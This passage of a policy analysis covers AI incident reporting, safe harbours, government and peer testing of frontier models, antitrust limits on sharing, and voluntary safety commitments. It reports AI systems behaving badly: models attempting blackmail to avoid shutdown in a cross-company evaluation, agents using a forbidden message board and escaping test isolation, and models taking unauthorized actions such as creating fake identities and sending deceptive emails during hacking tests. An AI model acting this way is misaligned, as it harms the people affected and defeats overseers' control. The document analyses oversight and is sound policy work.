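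Even generous legal protection doesn't guarantee steady participation. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of threat indicators shared through the government's automated system fell by 93% from 2020 to 2022, largely because one major contributor stopped sharing. Congress then let the Act lapse at the end of September 2025 and revived it only temporarily that November. Companies that aren't sure their protection will last have a reason to share less.

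The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require companies in sectors such as energy and healthcare to report serious incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24 hours. The law keeps reports confidential, bars their use as evidence in court and prevents regulators from taking action based on a report alone. If a company doesn't report, CISA can subpoena the information and pass what it obtains to regulators or prosecutors. A company is therefore treated much better if it reports on time than if CISA has to subpoena the information.

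This is probably the best existing model for combining a duty with protection, but it needs a final rule to take effect. The consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions still described the deadlines as proposals in May 2026. There is therefore no record yet of how candid the reports will be.

### Four kinds of protection

People often use "safe harbour" for any rule that makes reporting less risky, but the sectors above use four different protections:

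**Confidentiality** keeps a report from the public and competitors. This protects the company's reputation, but it doesn't protect the company from the government that receives the report. Confidentiality also depends on the recipient's computer security. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, gathered the views of 23 experts on reporting attacks against AI agents. A full report might include an agent's messages, memory and connections to other systems. The experts warned that such reports could leak and that attackers could target the reporting system.

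**Immunity from penalties** removes or reduces the fine for the incident. It usually leaves in place any penalty for failing to report.

**Limits on use in court** prevent others from using the report itself as evidence, but not from proving the same facts with other sources. AI developers may value these limits more than immunity, because damages from a private lawsuit can be far larger than a regulator's fine.

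**A separate recipient** lets a company report an incident to a body that can't punish it. California appears to offer this, since companies report to Cal OES and only the Attorney General can seek fines. But Cal OES may pass reports to other state agencies, so the separation isn't complete.

| Scheme | Reporting | Confidential? | Immunity from penalties? | Limits on use in court? | Separate recipient? |
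|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's aviation system | Voluntary | Yes | For inadvertent violations | The FAA can't use reports against pilots | Yes |
| EU Regulation 376/2014 | Mandatory and voluntary | Yes | For most inadvertent violations | Some, depending on national law | Varies by country |
| US medical device makers | Mandatory | Mostly not | No | A report isn't an admission of fault | No |
| US automated-driving order | Mandatory | Partly | No | No | No |
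| 2015 cybersecurity act | Voluntary | Yes | Regulators' use is limited | Yes | Mostly |
| CIRCIA, once in effect | Mandatory | Yes | Regulators can't act on the report alone | Yes | Mostly |

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of one protection, because most of the schemes that protect reporters combine several. Only 23 of 800 companies joined the US railroad scheme, which was confidential and modelled on aviation, so confidentiality isn't enough to make companies take part.

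AI regulators could learn more by introducing protections one at a time. A regulator could start by limiting the use of near-miss reports in court, add immunity from fines a year later, and compare the number and detail of reports in the two years. The results would be rough because there are only a handful of frontier developers, but they would still be better than guesses based on aviation.

### The White House's demand in October 2026

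In the autumn of 2026, the US government alternated between threats and protection. In September, Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that the administration's new framework for advanced AI had no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents caused by unreleased models. Later that month, President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force named after the administration's preferred term for AI.

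On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and other incidents, the task force told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. Curi and colleagues broke the story under a headline that used the word "mandate". Aydogan (2026) reports in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the task force described disclosure as a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but specified no penalty or means of enforcement. Without a legal penalty, this duty isn't mandatory in the sense that California's is. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the demand a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

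*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force also warned companies that it would not tolerate late notification or inadequate repairs. The false homicide tip shows why a threat about lateness can backfire. Anthropic's model sent the tip to the Philadelphia police in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. The police criticized the delay of about two months, most of which came before Anthropic knew what had happened. If the government punishes that kind of delay, a company that finds a problem in its old logs will be worse off than one that never looks.

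The administration's main threat was legal liability. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House wanted to rely on lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, but that experts doubted whether US law covered rogue agents. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects conflicts over who pays.

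This was close to the worst combination for candor. Companies faced no stated penalty for staying silent, and reporting an incident might give evidence to anyone who wanted to sue them. In the formula above, the government had raised *L* without setting *F*. The demand could still have some effect, since AI companies want contracts and goodwill from the government, but that pressure works best on companies that expect the government to find out about incidents they don't report.

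### A protocol and ten voluntary practices

*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting on October 15. That gave it 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle advanced AI. Stan reports that the task force didn't discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting. Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary and one of the task force's leaders, got the job of building a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

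The next day NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents, and its definitions are better suited to AI than those in most existing laws. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. It doesn't count if an attacker tricked the agent into the action, because the agent was then following somebody's instructions.

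A control near miss is an event that didn't become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The message board that OpenAI's agents were using in May would probably have qualified as a near miss, and perhaps as an incident.

Companies that follow the practices would notify affected parties and the government, and share information publicly. Hoefer explains that the practices provide channels for reporting incidents and near misses to the three agencies. The practices also call for tamper-resistant logs, a root cause analysis and a report on what happened. These records would make a company's account far easier to check, but would be just as useful to someone suing it. The NSA (2026) strongly encourages organizations to adopt the practices, but voluntary guidance can't prevent a court from ordering a company to hand over its records.

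It was still unclear how companies would share the information. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published on November 2, summarizes a May workshop with more than 400 participants and lists information sharing as an area for future work.

It was also unclear how independent the recipients would be. One is the Commerce Department's AI testing center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its staff had begun reporting informally to a White House office. The task force's leaders also include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an agency that could sue AI companies over unsafe products. Pilots trust NASA with reports of their mistakes because it is separate from the FAA, but AI developers have no assurance of a similar separation.

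### The November advice to limit liability

On November 12 the task force changed its approach. At a closed White House meeting, its officials advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least the next 12 months, to encourage AI companies to report major security incidents. They said the usual standards for acting on cyber incidents might be out of date and could discourage companies from sharing important information.

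The fullest account, 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), on a Chinese financial news site, relies on one unnamed official. That is weak evidence for a significant policy change, although the account is specific about who attended and what they discussed. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on a software company's website, calls the advice a 12-month safe harbor, which is an overstatement because advice to agencies doesn't by itself change their rules.

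If agencies followed the advice, companies would get only one of the four protections, immunity from penalties, and only from federal regulators. Customers, victims and state attorneys general could still sue. A year is also short compared with the time a lawsuit takes. Because the 2015 cybersecurity act lapsed, a company that reported an incident in month 11 would have good reason to ask whether the promise still applied in month 13.

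The advice acknowledges that October's threats could discourage reporting. It came within two months of an FTC signal that it might take legal action against AI companies over product safety, and a company's lawyers would probably want the new policy in writing before relying on it. At the same meeting, Michael described working with companies on reporting standards. A written protocol could settle much of the uncertainty if it specified who may see a report and how they may use it.

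### Who should have to report near misses

CSET, the Frontier Model Forum and GovAI all accept some mandatory incident reporting, but they disagree about near misses.

In the CSET paper, Dixon and Frase propose three reporting channels. Organizations would have to report certain incidents and could voluntarily report others, and the public could also submit reports. An independent board would investigate significant incidents. The public channel would probably add little information about near misses. By September 2023, the AI Incident Database held 2,813 reports about 547 incidents, or about five per incident, which suggests that much of the public's effort goes into reporting events that are already well known.

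The Frontier Model Forum would leave near misses to voluntary channels like its own, while GovAI would make reporting them mandatory and test safe harbours. The Forum has a good point that companies may share technical detail more freely with each other than with a regulator. But the government can't learn from an industry channel what members decide not to share, and the channel doesn't cover companies that haven't joined.

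Experience in other sectors supports GovAI's case for a duty to report. Medical device makers must report dangerous malfunctions even if nobody has been hurt, and European aviation workers must report many near misses. This experience also suggests that protecting those who report matters a lot, so a near-miss duty with fines and no safe harbour would be a poor version of GovAI's proposal.

A sensible compromise would extend short mandatory reports to a few observable near misses, such as an agent reaching the internet from a test that was supposed to be isolated. Companies would send these reports to a body that can't fine them. Fuller explanations could remain voluntary and have stronger legal protection.

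AI also lacks anything like the FAA's channels for individual workers. Wei and Heim point out that an industry can collect more information by running separate reporting systems for different groups. California protects certain employees who report dangers, but whistleblowing may end a career. A pilot can write to NASA without accusing her airline of anything. An AI engineer who had seen agents using a forbidden message board might have been willing to send that kind of report, even if the company's lawyers would not have approved a formal one.

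### Whether a safe harbour shields negligence

Safe harbours could let a careless company escape the consequences of its failures by reporting them. Aviation deals with this mainly by attaching conditions. NASA's system doesn't protect pilots who break rules deliberately or are involved in accidents, and the EU's protections exclude severe recklessness. Under the FAA's disclosure program for companies, an airline can avoid a fine if it reports a violation before the FAA discovers it, stops it immediately and carries out an agreed repair.

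The same conditions would suit AI developers. If OpenAI had reported the message board in May and fixed the underlying problem, a safe harbour could have protected it from a penalty for the weak controls. The protection would not have covered the July breach if OpenAI had reported the problem but restarted the tests without fixing it.

The AI Incident Reporting Act would let people harmed by an incident sue using evidence other than the report, but they may not know what happened, and the developer's logs may be the only proof. A developer should therefore have to notify the people and companies affected before it receives any protection, and should not be able to shield its original logs by attaching them to a report.

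Safe harbours could also make companies less careful, because they reduce the cost of an incident. How much this matters depends on whether the company would have been caught anyway. Suppose a $1 million safeguard would prevent an incident that otherwise has a 50% chance of happening, and that the cost of reporting and the penalty for silence are the same as before.

| | Chance of discovery | Cheapest choice without a safe harbour | Expected saving from the safeguard | With a safe harbour that cuts the cost of reporting to just under $0.6 million |
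|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden internal incident | 10% | Stay silent, at an average cost of $0.6 million | $0.3 million, so the company doesn't buy it | The company reports, and still doesn't buy the safeguard |
| Harm to a known victim | 90% | Report, at a cost of $5 million | $2.5 million, so the company buys it | The company reports, but no longer buys the safeguard |

The safe harbour gets the hidden incident reported and barely weakens deterrence, because the company never expected to pay the full $5 million. The visible incident would have been reported anyway, so there the safe harbour only makes the company less careful.

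Safe harbours are therefore most useful for near misses and internal failures, and hardest to justify when a company has harmed someone who already knows about it. NASA's system and the Danish law both excluded accidents, which is about the right limit. The November advice, as reported, offered protection for major incidents and didn't mention near misses.

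## Sharing model evaluations with governments and competitors

Model evaluations are easier to verify than incident reports if the developer shares enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The US and UK governments mostly get access to models by agreement. In 2026 the US government began to influence when companies could release their models, which makes it harder to tell how voluntary the sharing is.

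### What a developer can share

A developer can share a summary of its evaluations, the full results, the test methods or the model itself.

| What the developer shares | What an outsider can check | What the outsider has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Published summary | Whether the claims fit together and match earlier ones | The results, and the choice of which to include |
| Full results, with transcripts | Whether the results support the conclusions | That the developer tested thoroughly and left nothing out |
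| Test methods | Whether the tests are any good, and how released models score on them | The scores of models that outsiders can't use |
| Access to the model | Most claims about its behavior, using new tests if necessary | That the company will release or use the same version |

Suppose a model can break into a certain test server in 5% of attempts. A developer that lets it try once will probably see it fail, and can truthfully report that failure in a published summary. But a criminal could let the model try many times. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 40% for 10 attempts and more than 99% for 100. Full results would show that the developer tried only once, and access to the model would let a tester try 99 more times.

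Ruling out a danger takes even more work. If a model fails all 10 attempts at a task, a tester can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below 26%. Lowering that figure to 1% takes about 300 failures in a row. A government with a few days of access to a model may therefore learn that it is dangerous, but will find it much harder to establish that it is safe.

Sharing test methods, unlike sharing results, can make the tests less reliable. Once the questions are public, they can end up in the training data of later models, which then score well without being any safer or more capable. Testers therefore keep some questions secret, even though this makes their results harder to check.

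The type of access also affects what testers can learn. A tester with the same access as a customer can find out how well a model's safeguards work, but may need a version with fewer safeguards to learn what the model could do without them.

### The US and UK testing agreements

The US government's testing center, CAISI, made its first agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. MeriTalk reports that CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI brought the number of companies to five, but Meta was not among them.

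According to NIST, the agreements cover joint research and tests before and after release. Experts from across the government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and some testing can take place in classified facilities.

Little else is public. NIST's announcement of the May agreements gives the total number of evaluations but doesn't name the models or describe the results. It also doesn't specify how long before release a company must provide a model, or what happens if CAISI finds something dangerous, so outsiders can't tell whether a test has ever delayed a release.

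The American and British institutes were more open in 2024, when they published joint reports on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. The o1 report gave scores that readers could compare, such as the 45% of the US institute's 40 hacking challenges that o1 solved and the 35% solved by the best of the other models tested. The institutes warned that they had limited time and resources, so the model might be capable of more than they had found.

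Britain also relies on agreements. It signed non-binding memorandums of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. Leading developers had agreed at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park to let governments test their models, but Politico reported in April 2024 that most had not yet given the British institute access to them before release. Access has improved since then, though it still depends on each company's consent.

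### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The order, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. It would work in three steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified test of the model's hacking abilities.
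2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose these partners together. They get early access so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The order counts the period of up to 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release, though news reports often describe it as access for up to 30 days before release. A developer could also provide the model for much less than 30 days. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) notes that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. Lawfare reports that Trump canceled a signing ceremony for the earlier version after objections from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other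 technology leaders. Some of them feared that voluntary review would lead to licensing.

The order also gave the leading role to the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA. NIST, which had run the government's evaluations until then, has only a consulting role. The NSA presumably knows more about hacking than NIST, but security agencies are less likely to publish what they find. The order's test for covered models measures only hacking ability, so a model unusually good at helping people make biological weapons might not be covered.

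### What is known about the framework

The administration finished the framework by its August deadline but decided not to publish it. An official told Axios that the government didn't have to broadcast material to everyone "just because things are unclassified" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

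The public knows about the framework mostly from leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

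The results of testing a nearly finished model will probably apply to the version people end up using. But testing this late leaves the developer little time to fix anything, and it's too late to prevent harm during training and internal testing. The research model that was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach would never have reached this stage, because OpenAI didn't plan to release it.

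Under one of the leaked terms, the developer's own employees would have only limited access to the model during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, points out that many earlier proposals overlooked internal use. The restriction could be valuable, but it would last 30 days at most, and the company might already have been using the model for months.

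The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. Testing before release matters more for these models because the developer can't withdraw them if later tests go badly. In one respect, though, they need outside testing less, since anyone can test them after release. Nolan adds that the exclusion covers the Chinese models that worry Washington most. It may also put American developers of open models at a disadvantage if customers come to prefer models they see as government-approved.

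### Whether the framework is voluntary

The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Kahn (2026) reports that the department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad.

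The order also covered foreigners living in the US, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't quickly check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The restrictions lasted 18 days, according to Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026).

The government's reasons for the order are unclear. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government has not published it. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions a claim that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without the White House's permission. Anthropic called the order a "misunderstanding", and LBC quotes its warning that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases across the industry. An essay on the Harvard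 Law Review's blog argues that export-control law must be stretched to cover what the government did.

On June 26, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. OpenAI said the government had asked for this limit and knew who the partners were, and that it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default. On July 8 the administration approved a broad launch.

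In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues that these events turned the framework into licensing that is voluntary in name only. He writes that no single step amounts to a licensing system, but together they do, because other companies saw what happened to Anthropic. His Lawfare follow-up, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), points out that the public still doesn't know which models the framework covers, or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters a good deal to the British institute.

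The center is a left-leaning think tank that often criticizes Trump, but some people on the right agree with it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes the program as licensing that companies can't refuse. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, made a similar complaint to Nolan.

The administration says companies take part by choice. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and keep the US ahead in AI. The America First Policy Institute, which supports the framework, sees it as formalizing something companies were already doing. OpenAI, for example, gave trusted cybersecurity defenders early access to some models.

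The action against Anthropic is consistent with the order's wording, although Conner calls it a "stark contradiction" of the order. The clause about licensing limits only the section that contains it, and another clause preserves all existing agency powers. A developer that stays out of the framework therefore faces no penalty under the order but remains exposed to export controls. Joining doesn't protect it either, because the order creates no rights that companies could enforce in court. The EU's code of practice at least gives signatories a recognized way to comply with the law.

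The Anthropic case is also weaker evidence of coercion than it appears. The government can't have been punishing the company for refusing to join the framework, because the framework didn't exist until August. If the order was about sharing the model with a foreign company, it may have been an ordinary, if clumsy, use of national security powers. Conner himself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

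The GPT-5.6 launch is better evidence, because OpenAI changed its plans at the government's request. The company evidently didn't want the limited launch, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". The government has never had to show that it could force OpenAI to comply. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit system unless Congress had authorized it. But a company with a product ready to sell may prefer a two-week delay to a lawsuit that takes two years.

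Participation in the framework is therefore legally voluntary, but a leading developer would find it hard to refuse. It would be clearer that developers can refuse in practice if one released a covered model without offering it for review and suffered no consequences. Outsiders might not notice if this happened, because the government doesn't publish which models the framework covers or who has submitted them.

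Secrecy and informal pressure may also affect the quality of the tests. A developer that expects only technical feedback has good reason to help testers find problems, but if the results could delay a launch, it has a reason to provide only what the testers ask for. A published rule on when a result can delay a release would reduce this problem, because companies would at least know the possible consequences of a test.

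### Sharing through the Frontier Model Forum

Competitors can also share what they learn from evaluations. Under the agreement of March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange three categories of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes:

- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws that could make a model unsafe, such as jailbreaks or ways to poison its training data.
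- **Threats:** attempts to gain unauthorized access to models or manipulate them, including who is behind them and how they work.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

Recipients can check some of these categories of information more easily than others. A company that receives a jailbreak can try it on its own model within minutes. If it receives an internet address that an attacker has used, it can search its logs. But if a competitor warns that its unreleased model has become much better at designing viruses, the company has to trust the warning, since the Forum's description of the agreement doesn't mention access to members' models.

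In its February 2026 *Progress Update*, the Forum reported that members had shared information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It didn't say how often they had done so or which companies had contributed. One or two of the six members could be doing most of the sharing while the others free-ride.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests that members could also brief government officials about a new capability or the early results of internal tests. This would be useful when a danger is too uncertain to justify a formal report, but officials would hear only what the developer chose to mention.

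### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's models. Both published their results that August under the title *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All of these models were already on the market, but each company relaxed some of its external safeguards for the exercise.

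Anthropic looked for behavior such as flattering users, helping them do harm and trying to avoid being shut down. It found that OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason before answering, behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models in most respects. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help simulated users with dangerous requests, including some about drugs and biological weapons. Models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail their simulated operators to avoid being shut down.

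OpenAI tested how well the Claude models followed the right instructions, resisted jailbreaks, and avoided making things up or scheming. The models did well on the first test but were easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. In the tests of factual accuracy, they refused to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's models refused far less often but gave more wrong answers.

These findings are more credible than a company's results for its own models, because each company had a commercial reason to find faults in the other's models. Favorable findings are especially convincing for the same reason. But the exercise can't reliably rank the two companies. Each developed its tests while working on its own models, so it may already have fixed the problems that the tests detect. Each also knew much less about how to get the best performance from the other's models than from its own.

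The exercise also involved no unreleased models, which outsiders most need help to assess. A company would take a much bigger commercial risk by letting a competitor study a model before launch. The companies called the exercise a pilot, and it did not commit either of them to repeating it.

### The antitrust problem

Antitrust law gives AI companies another reason to be careful about what they tell each other. The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, such as those to fix prices or limit output. Exchanging information is not illegal in itself, but it can help companies reach such an agreement or serve as evidence of one. Private plaintiffs who win can recover three times their losses.

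The risk depends on what companies share. Details of a jailbreak carry little risk, because they help a company fix its product and reveal almost nothing about its business plans. Test results for an unreleased model are riskier, since they may show what the company is about to sell. Release dates, prices and computing budgets are riskier still, and safety tests rarely require companies to disclose them.

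Companies face the most antitrust risk when they agree on what to do with the results. A company that compares evaluations with a competitor and then decides by itself to delay a model probably faces little risk. But if both companies promise not to release their models until the models pass a certain test, customers could argue that the companies have agreed to restrict output.

Good intentions may not be a defense. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned its members from competitive bidding. The association argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court held that competitors can't justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is unsafe.

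The Forum worked with its members' experts and lawyers for about a year to determine what members could share, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. This is probably why the three categories cover technical dangers and leave out joint decisions about releasing models.

In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing down AI amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported the case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The plaintiffs will need evidence of an agreement, and public statements in favor of the same policy are weak evidence of one. But even a weak case can make lawyers more cautious about exchanging test results.

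Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman replied that safety work did not need to wait for one. The companies set up the Forum's agreement and tested each other's models without a waiver, which supports Altman's view. Amodei's case is stronger if the aim is for companies to agree on limits, which neither arrangement attempted.

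The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about this for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most respondents opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. A good precedent is the 2014 announcement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Similar guidance could assure companies that sharing jailbreaks and test methods is legally safe, without letting them coordinate their launches.

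Companies can learn from guidance what regulators will do, but it doesn't bind customers who sue, as the September lawsuit illustrates. Only Congress could fully remove the risk of such lawsuits, as it did for some exchanges of cyber threat information in 2015. Guidance is probably enough for most safety tests, since they don't require companies to discuss prices or release dates. Companies could also send sensitive results to a government tester, which could warn the other companies without revealing whose model was involved.

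### Whether governments should be able to demand access

Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can already evaluate a general-purpose model if it lacks the information to judge whether the provider is complying, or to investigate systemic risks. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and fine a provider that refuses. But this power is for investigating particular cases, so it doesn't guarantee that anyone tests every model before release.

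Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the US order contains the basic structure of a workable system but should have made it mandatory. The best reason to make it mandatory is that voluntary access can fail when a government needs it most. A developer can leave an agreement, offer a model too late for thorough testing or hold back the version that worries its own staff. Companies that never sign may also be the ones that test their own models least carefully.

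The case for requiring developers to let the government test their models is weaker than the case for requiring them to report serious internal incidents, because five leading American developers already allow such testing. A requirement would matter mainly for other developers, and for models that companies use only internally. It could also make engineers less cooperative. Testers rely on them to explain how the model works and to prepare special versions of it, and this help is harder to require by law than access.

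Every additional copy of a model gives someone another chance to steal it, and the versions most useful to testers are often the most dangerous. Testers can reduce the risk of theft by working on the developer's own servers, but the developer may then be able to watch the tests, which is unacceptable if they are classified.

The tests can also go wrong. Nolan reports that two models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations while the UK AI Security Institute was testing their hacking abilities. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The models created fake identities on the software site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and turned off important safeguards. In another case, Irregular, an outside testing company, set up a test incorrectly, and a Meta model got onto the internet and broke into another company's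 systems.

These incidents are a reason to require strict controls on testers, much as regulators accredit the firms that receive bank data. They are a weaker argument against access itself, since OpenAI's models caused more trouble when the company tested them on its own.

Developers worry that officials or outside testers will reveal trade secrets about how a model works. Morgan Lewis advises companies to examine who may use what they share, for what purposes and for how long. The executive order calls for protections of this kind, but companies that haven't seen the framework can't judge how strong they are. But most tests don't require a developer to explain how it built the model. A tester can learn a great deal by sending the model tasks and reading its answers, as OpenAI and Anthropic did.

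CAISI completed about 40 evaluations in roughly the first 20 months after its first agreements, or about two a month. If ten developers each released a model every two months, the government would receive five a month, and each might need separate tests for hacking, biology and loss of control. A duty that covered every model would either delay releases or lead to superficial tests. A superficial test could be worse than none if customers took it as proof that a model was safe.

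Compulsory access would therefore work best if it were narrow. A developer would have to let an accredited tester examine its most capable models, including those it uses only internally, and the tester would choose which ones to examine. This would work like tax audits, which cover only some returns but give everyone a reason to be honest. Testers would publish a summary of what they did, how long they had and what they could not test.

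The power to block a release should be separate, with published criteria and a right of appeal. Conner similarly proposes that Congress give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and review by the courts. It is less clear which agency should run the system. Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency because the public can question it. The NSA probably has better hackers, but the public cannot yet judge how well it tests AI models.

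## Safety standards: who signs, who complies and who stays outside

Safety standards deal with a developer's conduct, while testing a model shows only what the model can do. A law can require a developer to publish a safety framework of its own design, to meet a standard that applies to every developer, or to let an independent auditor check whether it complies.

### What outsiders can check

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. Anyone can therefore see what a company has promised and when the promises change. But the act sets no minimum for how safe a framework must make the company's models. A company that violates its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that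 it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Each precise promise therefore carries some legal risk, which a company can reduce by being vague.

A common standard would remove much of this advantage. Suppose one developer promises to test every model for four weeks before release, but tests for only three. A competitor promises "appropriate" testing and spends two days on it. Under a law like California's, the more careful developer has broken its own framework and the careless one probably hasn't. If a common standard required two weeks of testing, the careful developer would pass and the careless one would fail.

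Neither rule helps unless someone outside the company can find out how long the tests lasted, as an auditor with access to records and staff could. Illinois will require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, and the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes this as the first such requirement in any state. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, list regular audits among the requirements of New York's RAISE Act, but if Morrison Foerster is right, these can't be annual independent audits. But an audit is only as demanding as the document the auditor uses. If auditors checked each of the two developers only against its own framework, the careless one would still pass.

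Few developers have invited outside reviews of their compliance with their own safety frameworks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that customers, governments and other developers often can't tell whether a company follows its framework. By then, Anthropic and G42, an Emirati company, had committed to commissioning such reviews.

### The White House commitments of 2023

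Seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined the following year. The commitments included testing, information sharing, security and public reporting.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. A company got a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 gave enough evidence that it had met the indicator. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363 (75.6%) and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

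| Company | Share of indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% |
| Google | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% |
| Amazon, Meta | 66.7% each |
| IBM | 53.3% |
| Adobe, Nvidia, Salesforce | 50.0% each |
| Cohere | 43.3% |
| Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 36.7% each |
| Apple | 13.3% |

The 16 companies scored 53% on average. The paper's text gives Adobe 36.7%, but its reported averages are possible only if Adobe scored 50%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 scored zero.

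The results for information sharing show how easily a company can keep a loosely worded promise. All 16 companies got credit for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US government's AI safety institute. Only nine showed that they had shared information with other companies, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had an arrangement for giving the government non-public information.

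The scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish evidence, and a company with excellent security might prefer not to describe it. But the public can't rely on a promise that nobody can check, and the White House created no way to monitor compliance.

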